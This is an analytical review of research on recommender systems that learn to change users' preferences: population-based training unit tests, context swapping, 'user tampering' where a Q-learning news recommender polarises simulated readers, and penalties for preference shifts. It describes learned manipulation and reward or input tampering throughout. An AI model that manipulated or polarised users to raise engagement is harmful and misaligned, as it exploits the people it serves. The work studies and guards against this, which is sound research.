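Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. A learner that always cooperates averages a reward of 0 per step, while one that always defects averages −0.5. Cooperating gives a higher discounted return if the discount factor γ is above 0.5, but a myopic learner, with γ at 0, should defect. In this test, cooperation counts as failure because it corresponds to accepting fewer clicks now to have more profitable users later.

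Each learner's policy was a single number that set its probability of defecting. The researchers trained it with REINFORCE, a standard method that makes an action more likely when a high reward follows, and set γ to 0. These learners passed the test and almost never learned to cooperate.

The researchers then added *population-based training*, which trains many learners in parallel. After each interval, it ranks them by performance, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and randomly adjusts settings such as the learning rate. It is a form of *meta-learning*, in which an outer learning process shapes an inner one. Krueger, Maharaj and colleagues had warned in an earlier workshop paper, *Misleading meta-objectives and hidden incentives for distributional shift*, that meta-learning can create a hidden incentive to change the inputs. Population-based training is a particularly powerful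 form of meta-learning because it copies what the learners have learned as well as their settings, so it can select directly for behaviour.

In experiments with populations of 10, 100 and 1,000, the learners often ended up cooperating when the population was large and the interval was short. A larger population is more likely to contain a few learners with an unusually strong habit of cooperating, and a shorter interval gives the selection step more chances to spread that habit.

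### Why selection favours the long view

Learners failed the test both when selection took place every ten steps and when it took place every step. With the ten-step interval, selection ranks learners by results that partly reflect their earlier actions, so the failures could arise because selection covers a longer period than the learners consider. That doesn't explain the failures with the one-step interval, where the ranking used only that step's reward.

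This happens because each learner's previous action determines the situation it faces. A habitual cooperator has usually just cooperated, so it scores 0, while a habitual defector has usually just defected, so it scores −0.5. The cooperator therefore ranks first even when learners are compared on the reward from a single step.

A cooperator that switches to defecting does better for only one round. Suppose five learners all cooperate and score 0, with the myopic training left out for simplicity. Learner 1 starts to defect and scores 0.5, so the selection step copies it over learner 2. In the next round, learner 2 scores 0.5, but learner 1 scores −0.5 because it is now playing against its own defection. The selection step replaces learner 1 with a copy of learner 2, which changes nothing because both defect. Krueger and colleagues stop here and say that the cycle repeats. But if the same rules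 continue, both defectors score −0.5 in the third round while the others score 0. The selection step then begins to replace defectors with cooperators, and by the end of the fifth round all five cooperate again.

Two further experiments helped distinguish between the explanations. In the first, the researchers replaced population-based training with an outer loop that used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over each interval. Learners then cooperated only when the interval was longer than one step, which suggests that optimising over a longer time horizon is enough to reveal the incentive.

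The second experiment used Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer loop. The learner kept an average of the rewards it had received for each action, usually chose the action with the higher average, and acted at random 10% of the time. If the previous move were equally likely to be cooperation or defection, defecting would average 0 and cooperating −0.5. But a learner that usually cooperates mostly receives 0 for cooperating, and one that usually defects mostly receives −0.5 for defecting. The averages therefore mix the effect of the current move with that of the previous one.

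Ten of thirty Q-learners ended up cooperating most of the time, and some still did so in runs of 50,000 steps. But the researchers had started each learner with "cooperate" as its previous move and an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without this start, the learners always learned to defect. The experiment shows that setting γ to 0 doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, but it doesn't show that Q-learning often fails in practice.

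The other unit test involves prediction, which is closer to how most recommenders learn. A program predicts two random numbers that both average 0, so its best guess for each is 0. But if it guesses above 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly 0 at the next step. With squared error, guessing just over 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average error now and removes the first number's variance from the next step's error. This lowers the total error over time if the variance is above 0.25. Ordinary training passed this test too, but it often failed when population-based training was added.

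### A news site with ten types of reader

Krueger and colleagues next built a simulated news site with ten types of user and ten types of article. Each user type x has a *loyalty*, g(x), which determines how often users of that type visit, and an *interest*, W(x, y), in each article type y.

At each step, the simulator draws a visitor, choosing type x with probability proportional to e^g(x). The recommender sees her type and puts one type of article, a, in the top position. She then clicks an article type, which the simulator draws with probability proportional to e^W(x, y). Finally, the simulator updates her type's loyalty and interest:

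g(x) ← g(x) + α₁W(x, a)

W(x, a) ← W(x, a) + α₂.

It then rescales all of that type's interests so that their squares add up to 1. The researchers set α₁ to 0.03 and α₂ to 0.003.

Suppose a user type has an interest of 0.6 in politics, 0.8 in sport and 0 in everything else, and the recommender puts politics at the top. The type's loyalty rises by 0.03 × 0.6 = 0.018. If all ten types started with equal loyalty, this type's share of visits rises from 10.0% to about 10.2%. Its interest in politics rises to 0.603, and rescaling then lowers that to 0.602 and its interest in sport to 0.799.

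Both updates depend on the article at the top of the page, regardless of what the visitor clicks. That article doesn't affect her click, which depends on the interests she arrived with, so a recommendation can't make the current click easier to predict. It can only make later visitors more predictable, and a myopic learner isn't rewarded for that.

The formulas printed in the paper can't be exactly the ones that produced its results. The squares of a user's interests add up to 1, so even a user with one overriding interest would click that type of article at most about 24% of the time. No recommender could predict clicks more accurately than that, yet the paper reports accuracies above 60%.

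### Training with and without selection

The recommender was a small neural network that learned to predict which type of article each visitor would click. It chose the top article at random, in proportion to the probabilities it predicted. The researchers trained 20 recommenders at a time, each on its own copy of the site with the same starting users. In the runs with population-based training, they ranked the recommenders by accuracy every ten steps and replaced the worst four with copies of the best four. They ran 20 trials with this selection step and 20 without it, using matching random seeds.

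The experiment measured changes in interests by cosine distance, which is 0 if a user type's relative interests stay the same and 1 if they move to entirely different topics. It measured changes in the mix of users by Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is about 2.3 if an even mix of ten types shrinks to a single type.

With selection, the recommenders became accurate sooner and reached higher accuracy. The mix of users and their interests both changed faster, and the interests changed more overall. The site typically ended up with only one type of user after a few hundred steps. The text doesn't include the size of the differences between the two procedures.

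The faster change could have occurred even if selection didn't reward influence. Selection also favours better predictors, and an accurate recommender strengthens people's existing tastes by repeatedly showing them their favourite topics. Krueger and colleagues therefore compared selection with ordinary training at equal levels of accuracy. Below 60% accuracy, users changed less under selection than under ordinary training, and above 60% they changed more. The researchers infer that only fairly strong learners can exploit the incentive.

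The comparison leaves room for doubt because it pools results from all time steps. Recommenders trained with selection reached high accuracy earlier, so their users had longer to drift while accuracy was high. That could produce the same pattern without any reward for influence.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022) provides better evidence from a similar simulation with 100 random seeds. It made the chance of a click equal to the user's interest in the article shown, which avoids the 24% limit. In one version, the selection step scored recommenders as if users' interests had never changed. Interests then drifted less during training, without a meaningful loss of accuracy, so the original selection step had probably been rewarding recommenders for influencing users' interests. Even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users grow more interested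 in whatever they see.

It is uncertain how far these results apply to real news sites. Krueger and colleagues call their environment "an extremely crude representation of reality". The results also held only when the site started with a roughly even mix of users and users' loyalty changed faster than their interests. They suspect that quick changes in interests disrupt the prediction task too much for selection to exploit them.

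### Context swapping

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues propose *context swapping*, which moves learners between copies of the environment so that none benefits from the changes it makes. With N learners and N copies, learner i is in copy (i + t) mod N at step t. If N is larger than the selection interval, no learner returns to a copy before the next selection step.

For example, three learners might play the prisoner's dilemma, with A always cooperating and B and C always defecting. If each stays in its own copy of the game, A scores 0 per round and the others score −0.5, so the selection step favours A. Under context swapping, A always enters the copy that B has just left, B enters the one C has left, and C enters the one A has left. A cooperates after a defection and scores −1, B defects after a defection and scores −0.5, and C defects after A's cooperation and scores 0.5. The selection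 step therefore replaces A with a copy of C.

Context swapping reduced cooperation to nearly the level of ordinary training in both unit tests. The main exception was a population of ten with selection after every step, where learners still cooperated up to 20% of the time. No Q-learner ended up cooperating most of the time.

Context swapping didn't work on the simulated news site. It had no significant effect on how fast or how far users changed when the recommenders were trained with population-based training, and otherwise it mainly hampered learning. The copies of the site start with the same users but diverge, so a recommender that has adapted to one copy may predict badly in the next. Krueger and colleagues consider the method unsuitable for this environment.

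In the later experiments, context swapping slowed the drift at first because the recommenders learned more slowly, but it eventually led to more drift. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* attributes the increase to better predictions. Moving between groups of users kept the recommenders from fitting one group too closely, and the more accurate recommendations then reinforced people's tastes. The paper also notes that each recommender eventually returns to the same copy, so swapping weakens the incentive but doesn't remove it.

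### Myopic training with far-sighted testing

The same reasoning applies when a company uses A/B tests to choose its recommender, though Krueger and colleagues don't discuss this case. In an A/B test, a company gives two versions of a product to randomly chosen groups of users. Engineers may train every version to maximise only the next click, but if they then run each one for a month and keep the one with the most engagement, a version that happens to change its users in ways that raise engagement has an advantage.

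In the toy calculation at the start, opening a thirty-step session with ten unwelcome items increased total clicks. Myopic training gives a learner no incentive to find this opening. But if one version of the learner opened this way by accident, perhaps because of a bug, a test that counted clicks over whole sessions would select that version.

Counting only the end of a test can be worse, because it can favor changing users even when that loses clicks overall. In a fifteen-step session, the same opening gets 4.5 clicks instead of 6, but the user clicks on the last step with probability 0.7 instead of 0.4. The unit tests also ranked learners on the last step of each interval. An analyst who ignores the first weeks of an A/B test to let the novelty wear off would also ignore the clicks lost while changing users.

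A/B testing probably selects much more weakly than the experiments did. Companies compare a few versions at a time, and engineers decide which ones to try, whereas the unit tests produced the most failures with large populations and frequent selection. Noise in a live test can also hide a small benefit from changing users. Still, a large platform may repeat the process for years, and each new version usually builds on the last winner.

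The platform could reassign users to versions every day, as in context swapping, so that no version got sole credit for the users it had changed. But this would also hide delayed effects that the platform should care about. In the chocolate-and-kale model, a version that showed more kale would pass its more satisfied users on to its competitor, and chocolate would look better than it is.

Other ways of scoring a myopic learner can also restore its incentive to pursue long-term outcomes. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) found that myopic training stopped agents from learning to cheat over several steps, but that cheating returned when each step's reward depended on a simulated final outcome.

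Training data can have a similar effect without any selection step. *Discovering Agents* (2022) considers a recommender that maximises predicted clicks using a model of the opinions a user held before seeing any recommendations. If engineers fitted the click predictions to past users' responses, the predictions may already reflect how recommendations change opinions. If people had reacted differently to the content, the predictions would have been different, and so would the recommender's choices. The paper treats such adaptation as a sign that a system is influencing people in a goal-directed way.

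## User tampering: a news recommender that polarises simulated readers

Krueger and colleagues ran training procedures to find out which ones reward changing users. In a paper released in 2021 and published in 2023, Kasirzadeh and Evans looked for the same incentive in a causal diagram, then tested whether a learner would act on it. They define *user tampering* as a recommender changing a user's opinions, preferences or beliefs as part of a policy that increases long-term engagement. In their simulation, a news recommender learned to show partisan readers articles from the opposing side, which made them more partisan, and then to switch to articles from their own side.

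### Alice, Bob and the missing variable

Alice and Bob are students who have just joined a media platform. Its recommender has shown them the same three articles about student politics, and both have clicked all three. Alice clicked because she cares about politics, and Bob because his friends were in the cover photos. The recommender's records for the two are identical, but Alice is more likely than Bob to click an article about federal politics.

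The records therefore leave out the user's preferences, opinions and interests at a given step, which affect the next click. Kasirzadeh and Evans call these θ. Because θ is part of the user's latent state, the recommender never observes it.

They add θ to a *causal influence diagram*, a graph that shows how the decisions, events and rewards in a problem can affect one another. Squares stand for decisions, diamonds for rewards and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one variable may affect another, and a dashed arrow into a square shows what the recommender knows when it makes that decision. Each variable has a separate node for each time step.

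In the diagram without θ, the recorded state S_t and the recommendation A_t determine the next state, S_{t+1}, which includes any new click. Comparing the two states gives the reward, R_t. Adding θ introduces two important arrows. One runs from θ_t to S_{t+1}, because a user's opinions affect whether she clicks. The other runs from A_t to θ_{t+1}, because what she sees may affect her later opinions.

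Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that no practical redesign can remove the arrow from opinions to the recorded state. A recommender can't plan ahead without a record of how the user responded, and her responses depend on her opinions. They justify the arrow from recommendations to later opinions by the intuition that what people read affects what they think, and they don't claim to have a model of how this happens.

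### The path from a recommendation to a later reward

A recommendation can now lead to reward by two routes. On the ordinary route, A_t → S_{t+1} → R_t, the user sees an article and clicks it. On the other route,

A_t → θ_{t+1} → S_{t+2} → R_{t+1},

the article changes her opinions, and her new opinions make her more likely to click the next article.

Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, supply the formal term for what this route creates. An agent has an *instrumental control incentive* on a variable X if, for every optimal policy and some alternative decision d,

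E[U_{X_d}] ≠ E[U],

where both expectations take into account what the agent knows when it decides. U is the agent's reward. U_{X_d} is the reward it would get if it made the same decision as before but X took the value that d would have produced.

For example, suppose the best policy shows an alarming article that makes the reader anxious, whereas a calm article would have left her calm. Anxious readers click the alarming article 50% of the time, and calm readers click it 30% of the time. E[U] is then 0.5 and E[U_{X_d}] is 0.3, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the reader's mood. If calm and anxious readers clicked equally often, it would have no such incentive, even if the article made every reader anxious, because the definition doesn't count side effects that bring no reward.

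Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram admits such an incentive on X exactly when a chain of arrows leads from the decision through X to a reward. "Admits" means that the incentive exists for at least one set of numbers that fits the diagram. Their proof covers problems with a single decision, though choosing a whole policy at the outset can count as one. They also note that the method can't be used to compare the strength of incentives.

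By this test, a myopic recommender has no incentive to change the user's opinions, as expected. If only R_t counts, no path to the reward leads through θ_{t+1}, because the user's new opinions can't affect a click that has already happened. But the diagram has to include everything that selects the policy, such as the population-based training in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

### Tampering that a recommender could learn, and tampering that it does

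Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) warn in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that a diagram can rule out an *instrumental goal* but can never establish one. They say that an agent has an instrumental goal to cause an event if it can cause the event and the event increases its reward. Someone could draw an arrow from adverts to tastes in a diagram of RecoGym, for instance, but adverts have no effect on tastes there.

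Kasirzadeh and Evans use this concept in the first of their two definitions. User tampering is *learnable* for a recommender if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect θ at one or more time steps.

A recommender may not learn a strategy even when it could, so they also define what it means for a recommender to *exploit* user tampering. Let π be the policy that the recommender learned, and let π′ be the policy that the same training would have produced if recommendations had no effect on θ. The recommender exploits user tampering if π and π′ recommend different things in at least one state.

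*The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) makes a similar distinction between an instrumental control incentive, which concerns whether an optimal policy would benefit from controlling a variable, and intention, which concerns why an agent chose its policy. The definition of exploitation is closer to intention, because it depends on whether the influence on users affected what the recommender learned.

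The definition is broader than the word "tampering" suggests, because it doesn't separate changes that users would welcome from changes they would resent. A recommender that held back upsetting articles because they would put readers off the site would qualify, since it would behave differently if articles had no effect on readers. So would a platform that showed posts about a singer to people with no interest in her because some would become fans and engage heavily from then on, an example Kasirzadeh and Evans give. They also imagine a recommender that shows posts about basketball so that a later advert, in which someone enjoys a drink after a game, gets more engagement.

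### Why remedies for reward tampering don't carry over

Everitt, Hutter and colleagues study a related problem, in which an agent interferes with the process that gives it rewards. In one of their examples, an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. Its designers want only diamonds, but tiles on the floor control how much reward each object brings. The agent gets the most reward by stepping on the tiles until both objects bring a reward, then collecting both. They suggest that social media algorithms may already do something similar if they influence users' emotions to get more "likes".

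Kasirzadeh and Evans disagree with this classification. In their model, a click is worth 1 however the user's opinions change, so the reward function stays the same. The recommender changes the user, who is part of the environment. Because her opinions determine how the state changes after a recommendation, Kasirzadeh and Evans call this *transition tampering*.

The distinction affects which remedies work. One remedy for reward tampering makes the agent evaluate every possible future with its current reward function. The agent in the example then gains nothing from stepping on the tiles, because it still uses the old settings to evaluate the result. But a recommender with this remedy would still gain from polarising a reader who then clicks more, because each click earns the same reward as before.

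Kasirzadeh and Evans give a more formal reason. The remedies for tampering with the reward function assume *privacy*, which means the variable to be protected has no direct effect on the state. The user's opinions can't be private in this sense, because they affect her clicks and the state has to record those clicks.

But they compare user tampering with only one of the two problems in the earlier paper. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues also describe tampering with the *input* to the reward function, as when an agent tapes pictures of diamonds over its own camera. Input tampering is a closer match to user tampering, because if a platform counts clicks as a sign that articles are useful, and polarised readers click on articles that are no more useful than before, the recommender has made clicks a less reliable sign of usefulness.

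The remedies for input tampering probably wouldn't help much either. One is to reward the agent according to its beliefs about the true state of the world, but this works only if its observations sometimes reveal that state. A click log contains little evidence of whether an article was useful to the person who clicked it.

### Five readers and three news sources

In the experiment, the recommender makes 30 recommendations to each reader. Each time, it picks an article from a left-wing, a centrist or a right-wing source, and gets a reward of 1 if the reader clicks. The state consists of six counts, which are the number of articles shown to the reader and the number she has clicked for each source. The discount factor is 0.999, so a click at the end of the session counts almost as much as one at the start.

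The recommender trained on five types of reader, picked at random for each session. The table shows their starting probabilities of clicking an article from each source.

| Reader | Left-wing source | Centrist source | Right-wing source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong left | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Moderate left | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Centrist | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| Moderate right | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.30 |
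| Strong right | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.40 |

An appendix gives the polarisation rule. A reader counts as right-wing if she is more likely to click right-wing articles than either of the other kinds. Whenever the recommender shows her a left-wing article, her probability of clicking right-wing articles becomes

min(p × old probability, maximum).

The factor p is drawn uniformly at random between 1.01 and 1.10, so the probability rises by 5.5% on average. The same rule applies in reverse to left-wing readers. The rule takes effect whether or not the reader clicks the opposing article.

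The main text caps the probability of a click at 0.75, while the formula in the appendix caps it at 1. Kasirzadeh and Evans chose 0.75 so that no reader would end up clicking every article from their own side, and they call the figure arbitrary. After ten left-wing articles, a strong-right reader's probability of clicking a right-wing article rises from 0.40 to about 0.68.

They say the rule was inspired by findings from a field experiment by Bail and colleagues, in which people saw opposing views on social media. They don't claim that the rule simulates polarisation accurately, and they give no data to support the size of p.

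In this simulation, articles from a reader's own side have no effect on her opinions, and neither do centrist ones. Opposing articles never make her more moderate, less trusting of the site or more likely to leave. The recommender can therefore influence readers only by polarising them, and polarising them can only increase clicks.

### Profiling, polarising and satisfying

The recommender used Q-learning without a neural network. Large platforms would need deep Q-learning, but Kasirzadeh and Evans chose the version without a network because it provably converges towards the best policy. Deep Q-learning might have converged on a good policy that didn't polarise readers, even if a better one did.

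But the guarantee doesn't strictly apply here. It requires the state to contain everything in the history that helps to predict the next click, and the six counts leave out the order of events. A click on a left-wing article means less if it came after eight right-wing articles had polarised the reader than if it came first. The learner could therefore miss the best policy, though the loss is probably small.

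After training, they ran the policy for 10,000 sessions with each type of reader. With left-wing readers, the policy tried centrist and left-wing articles for roughly the first quarter of the session. For roughly the second quarter, it mostly showed right-wing articles, although these readers rarely click them. For the remaining half, it mostly showed left-wing articles, which the readers were now more likely to click.

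The policy polarised right-wing readers in the opposite direction. It must have started the same way for everyone, because all the counts are zero at the first step. A left-wing article in the opening phase therefore both tests right-wing readers' opinions and begins to polarise them.

The centrist reader, to whom the polarisation rule doesn't apply, was an exception. The policy recommended articles roughly in proportion to her starting preferences. Kasirzadeh and Evans take this as a sign that the recommender detected that it couldn't influence her. But she would click about 12 of the 30 articles if all of them were centrist, and only about 9 if half were centrist and a quarter came from each side. The policy may instead have failed to identify her in many sessions. For example, four centrist articles get an average of 1.6 clicks from her and 1.0 from a moderate reader, a difference too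 small to tell them apart reliably.

The same three phases appeared with four types of reader who weren't part of the training. One was an extreme-left reader who clicks left-wing articles half the time and other articles 5% of the time. Another was a right-wing reader who dislikes the centrist source, and who clicks left-wing articles 20% of the time, centrist articles 5% and right-wing articles 35%.

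This shows that the strategy doesn't depend on the exact starting probabilities, but it's an easy test. The recommender observes only counts of articles and clicks, not the probabilities, and new readers mostly produce counts that already appeared in training. The new readers also follow the same polarisation rule, so the test can't show how the policy would do if opposing articles affected people differently.

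### How much the strategy earns

Kasirzadeh and Evans compared the learned policy with a crude baseline that recommends at random for the first ten steps, then always picks the source with the best click rate in the session so far. The baseline earned about as much reward. They think this makes the result more concerning, because training kept converging on the policy that polarises readers even though other policies offered similar rewards. They retrained the recommender several times and got the same strategy with small variations.

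The baseline also polarises readers, so its score doesn't show how well a recommender could do without polarising anyone. The baseline's random phase includes about three opposing articles on average, which raise a strong partisan's probability of clicking from 0.40 to about 0.48. If it then always picked the right source, it would get about 11.7 clicks per session, compared with 10 without the polarisation rule.

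By a rough calculation, polarising a strong-left reader adds 0.8 of a click, or about 7%. Suppose she first sees four left-wing and three centrist articles while the recommender infers her political leaning, and clicks on an average of 1.9 of them. If the remaining 23 articles are all left-wing, she clicks on 9.2 more, for a total of 11.1. If the recommender instead shows eight right-wing articles and then 15 left-wing ones, she clicks on 10.0 more, for a total of 11.9.

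In this calculation, the best number of right-wing articles to show is seven or eight, which fits the length of the learned polarising phase. The gain would be larger if the recommender started with the information that the reader was on the strong left. It could then show about ten right-wing articles straight away, and the expected number of clicks would be 14.6, compared with 12 without polarising.

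Even then, the gain depends on numbers that Kasirzadeh and Evans chose. Polarising a strong partisan would lose clicks if sessions were shorter than 15 steps, or if the average rise per opposing article were less than about 2.6%. This is the trade-off from the toy calculation at the start, with percentage increases instead of fixed ones.

The simulator fixed the effect of opposing articles in advance, including its direction and size. The learner found out how to infer a reader's side from her clicks, give up clicks in the middle of the session, and switch back in time to benefit. It did this with no information about opinions and no instruction to influence them. The experiment is good evidence that a standard algorithm can find such a strategy and will keep finding it as long as it brings even a modest gain. It's much weaker evidence that the gain is large, and no evidence about real readers.

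The experiment also lacks the comparison that the definition of exploitation requires, which is to fix p at 1, so that articles have no effect on readers, and train again to get π′. Kasirzadeh and Evans report no such run, and infer exploitation from what the trained policy recommends. The inference is convincing, since a recommender has no other obvious reason to show a left-wing reader a long run of right-wing articles. But the definition would have to allow for some chance differences before anyone could use it to compare two trained policies. The six counts can take about 1.6 million combinations of values before the last recommendation, and the policies from two training runs would almost certainly differ for at least one combination, even if readers' opinions could not change.

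### A deep-learning successor

No one seems to have repeated the experiment with deep learning. The closest work is a master's thesis it inspired, Sparr's *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems* (2022). Sparr trained a deep Q-network that received up to 100 past recommendations and the reader's response to each, and tested it on 1,000 simulated readers.

Each reader's political belief is a number from −1 (left) to 1 (right), and each article has a bias on the same scale. If d is the article's bias minus the reader's belief, her belief moves by an amount proportional to

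d(1 − d²).

Articles close to a reader's own view attract her, and distant ones repel her. For a reader at −0.3, a neutral article at 0 gives 0.27, which moves her towards the centre. A far-right article at 0.9 gives −0.53, which pushes her further left. Under this rule, a recommender could also polarise readers by showing them articles slightly more extreme than their own views, so it wouldn't have to give up clicks by showing them articles they dislike.

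The thesis isn't a replication, because its user model offers little reward for polarising people. The chance of a click depends on how far the article is from the reader's views, so extremists are no more likely than moderates to click an article that matches their views. Sparr rewarded one deep recommender equally for every click. To study deliberate manipulation, Sparr rewarded another only for clicks on far-left and far-right articles, and a third only for clicks on articles near the centre. Sparr says the thesis isn't meant to prove that such manipulation is happening or even possible with current methods.

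Sparr's readers can also leave. Their satisfaction falls each time they pass over an article, and below a certain level they may leave permanently. In a test with random recommendations, readers began to leave after about 30 articles, and all had gone by about 80. In the earlier experiment, readers stayed through a long run of unwelcome articles, so the platform lost only the clicks they didn't make. If real readers left instead, the polarising phase would be riskier and might not gain the platform any clicks overall.

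### Unsafe or unviable?

Kasirzadeh and Evans use the diagram to argue more broadly that a media recommender built entirely with reinforcement learning is "necessarily either unsafe, or almost certainly commercially unviable". Platforms will reward engagement because their business depends on it, and they use reinforcement learning to plan ahead. A recommender that does both has to record how users respond, so the diagram always contains a path through their opinions. A platform could remove that path only if it stopped rewarding engagement or stopped planning ahead.

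The path in the paper's diagram isn't enough to establish an incentive. By the paper's own account, an instrumental goal exists only if changing users' opinions increases the reward, and the diagram can't show that it does. That depends on how easily people's opinions change, how long the changes last and how many users leave in the meantime. The paper also says that a strategy that can be learned may never appear in the policy a recommender learns.

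The trade-off between engagement and safety may also be less severe than they suggest. Everitt, Carey and colleagues propose rewarding a recommender for the clicks that a separate model predicts from the user's original opinions. The recommender would then get no extra reward for changing her opinions, but it would still be rewarded for showing her things she likes. This works only if the model's predictions leave out the effects of earlier recommendations, the difficulty that *Discovering Agents* raised.

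## Predicting and penalising preference shifts

Everitt, Carey and colleagues suggest rewarding a recommender according to users' original opinions. To do this, a platform has to know what those opinions were, but its logs contain only slates and responses. Carroll and colleagues developed a way to estimate preferences from such logs. They recommend that platforms use it before deploying a new policy, first to predict how the policy would change users' preferences and then, if the changes look worrying, to retrain the policy with a penalty for causing them.

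### Inferring preferences from choices

The method uses a neural network that takes a user's past slates and choices and outputs a belief about her current preferences, meaning a probability for each set of preferences she might have. Researchers can't check this belief directly, so they combine it with an assumed choice model to predict which item she will pick next, and compare that prediction with the item she did pick:

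P(x | slate, history) = Σ P(x | u, slate) · P(u | history).

Here x is an item, and the sum runs over all possible preferences u. The first factor comes from the choice model and the second from the network.

Suppose every user prefers either comedy or drama, and the choice model assumes that a user offered one of each picks her preferred kind 90% of the time. If the network estimates a 60% chance that a user prefers comedy, the predicted chance that she picks the comedy is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1, or 58%. If users with similar histories actually pick the comedy 74% of the time, training raises the network's estimate to 80%, where the prediction is also 74%. The network can therefore estimate preferences that the logs don't record, but its estimates depend on the assumed 90%.

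Carroll and colleagues consider an assumption of this kind almost unavoidable. Existing algorithms can learn both how hidden preferences change and how they affect choices, but only if the changes are linear and the researcher knows how many hidden variables there are. It is still less restrictive to assume only the choice model than to also specify in advance how users will change, as both Krueger's team and Kasirzadeh and Evans did.

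### Simulating a policy that nobody has deployed

To predict the effect of a new policy, the method extends a user's history one step at a time. The new policy chooses a slate based on the history so far. The network estimates the user's preferences, and the choice model converts the estimate into a probability of picking each item. The program draws an item according to those probabilities, adds the slate and the item to the history, and repeats. Averaging over many runs gives the user's expected preferences over time under a policy they have never encountered.

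These extended histories may be unlike anything in the logs. Carroll and colleagues hope that real logs will be varied enough, since they usually come from many different policies. But a policy trained on the learned user model could still exploit that model's errors, as happened with Virtual Taobao.

Earlier policies may already have changed what long-standing users want. A second version of the method therefore estimates a user's starting preferences from her later choices, then predicts how they would have developed if she had seen different slates from the beginning. In tests, these predictions were generally somewhat less accurate than predictions of future preferences.

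### Simulated users on a circle

Carroll and colleagues tested the method on simulated users because they needed to be able to look up the users' true preferences. They represented each user's preferences, and each item, as a direction on a circle. A user's engagement with an item is the cosine of the angle between the two directions, which is 1 for a perfect match, 0 at a right angle and −1 for opposite directions.

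A slate is a mixture of item types in set proportions. The user picks type x with probability proportional to

(share of x in the slate) × e^(β cos θ),

where θ is the angle between x and her preferences. If β is 0, she picks at random from whatever is on the slate. The higher β is, the more reliably she picks the items that suit her best. She has to pick something every time, so she can't ignore a bad slate.

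In this simulation, β depends on the user's preferences, with a peak of 1 at 80 degrees and a peak of 4 at 270 degrees, so users are most predictable at 270 degrees. The recommender is rewarded for predictability only indirectly, because a predictable user picks fewer items that don't suit her, which raises engagement. By the formula above, a user who sees an evenly mixed slate has an average engagement of about 0.45 at 80 degrees and 0.86 at 270 degrees, or about 4.5 and 8.6 in total over ten steps.

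The users' initial preferences cluster around 130 degrees, with a standard deviation of 20, so they start fairly close to the lower peak and far from the higher one.

### How the simulated users change

The rules for changing preferences come from economics. *A Theory of Chosen Preferences* (Bernheim, Braghieri and colleagues, 2021) describes people as adopting worldviews that shape how they judge their experiences. Someone considering a new worldview asks what she would do if she held it, then judges the result by both worldviews, giving her present one a weight of λ and the new one a weight of 1 − λ.

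Carroll and colleagues apply this to preferences and set λ to 0.9. Suppose a user's feed will contain only opera. Her enjoyment of opera is 0.2 on the engagement scale, but she could adopt preferences that would raise it to 0.9. Keeping her present preferences scores 0.2 and changing them scores 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.27, so she is more likely to change them. The simulated users tend to adopt preferences that their feed will satisfy.

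Simulated users expect the feed to resemble the last slate, but with its mix exaggerated. The expected share of each item type is proportional to the cube of its share in that slate, so after a slate of 60% opera and 40% ballet, a user expects 77% opera. A recommender can therefore change a user's preferences by repeatedly showing slates dominated by one type of item, because the user will expect more of the same and adapt to enjoy it.

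Carroll and colleagues deliberately chose a set-up in which a policy would act on the incentive to shift preferences, so their results can't show how common such behaviour is. CITRIS, a University of California research institute, nevertheless reported the study as evidence that "certain recommender systems try to manipulate user preferences", although the recommenders were policies trained on these simulated users.

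### Safe shifts and the penalty

Few people would want a recommender to keep their tastes fixed, but it is hard to define which changes are good. Carroll and colleagues therefore list a few *safe shifts*, which are paths that users' preferences could take and that they trust not to be especially harmful, and flag policies that take users far from these. The approach is deliberately cautious and will sometimes penalise a harmless or welcome change because it isn't on the list.

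They use two safe shifts. The first, which they call very crude, assumes that a user keeps her initial preferences. The second is the *natural preference shift*, which is how her preferences would change if she saw random slates. Ideally, they would know how she would change if she could survey all the available content and had full control over her own development. Nobody can collect data on such a person, but random slates at least remove the recommender's influence over what she sees.

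The distance between a policy's effect and a safe shift is

D = Σ E[x · u_policy − x · u_safe],

where x is the item she picks at each step, u_policy is her preferences under the policy, and u_safe is her preferences under the safe shift. Each product is an engagement score, so D measures how much better her picks suit the preferences she has acquired than the ones she would otherwise have had. Suppose a policy moves a user from 130 to 270 degrees and she picks an item at 270. The item scores 1 by her new preferences and −0.77 by her initial ones, which adds 1.77 to the distance.

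If she picks an item at 200 degrees instead, the distance is zero, because that item is 70 degrees from both sets of preferences. Her preferences have moved just as far, but the measure registers a shift only when the shift affects how well her picks suit her. Carroll and colleagues note that other measures could easily replace it.

The penalised objective subtracts both distances from engagement. Let R be engagement by current preferences, R₀ the same picks scored by initial preferences, and R_N the same picks scored by natural preferences. With penalty weights ν₁ and ν₂, the objective is

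R − ν₁(R − R₀) − ν₂(R − R_N) = (1 − ν₁ − ν₂)R + ν₁R₀ + ν₂R_N.

The penalty therefore amounts to a weighted average of three scores. The experiment weighted them equally, which corresponds to setting both ν₁ and ν₂ to one third. If both were one half, the user's current preferences would drop out of the objective. The training algorithm printed in the paper adds the distance instead of subtracting it, which would reward shifts, but the results suggest this is a misprint.

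### What the penalty achieved

In the first experiment, Carroll and colleagues trained and scored policies directly on the simulated users. To speed up training, they gave the policies running estimates of each user's initial, current and natural preferences, far more information than Kasirzadeh and Evans's recommender had.

The table shows the average total per simulated user. The last column is the sum of the other three, apart from rounding.

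| Policy | Current preferences | Initial preferences | Natural preferences | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic, no penalty | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 | 9.69 |
| Long-horizon, no penalty | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 | 6.33 |
| Myopic, penalised | 6.20 | 3.61 | 3.10 | 12.90 |
| Long-horizon, penalised | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 | 16.05 |

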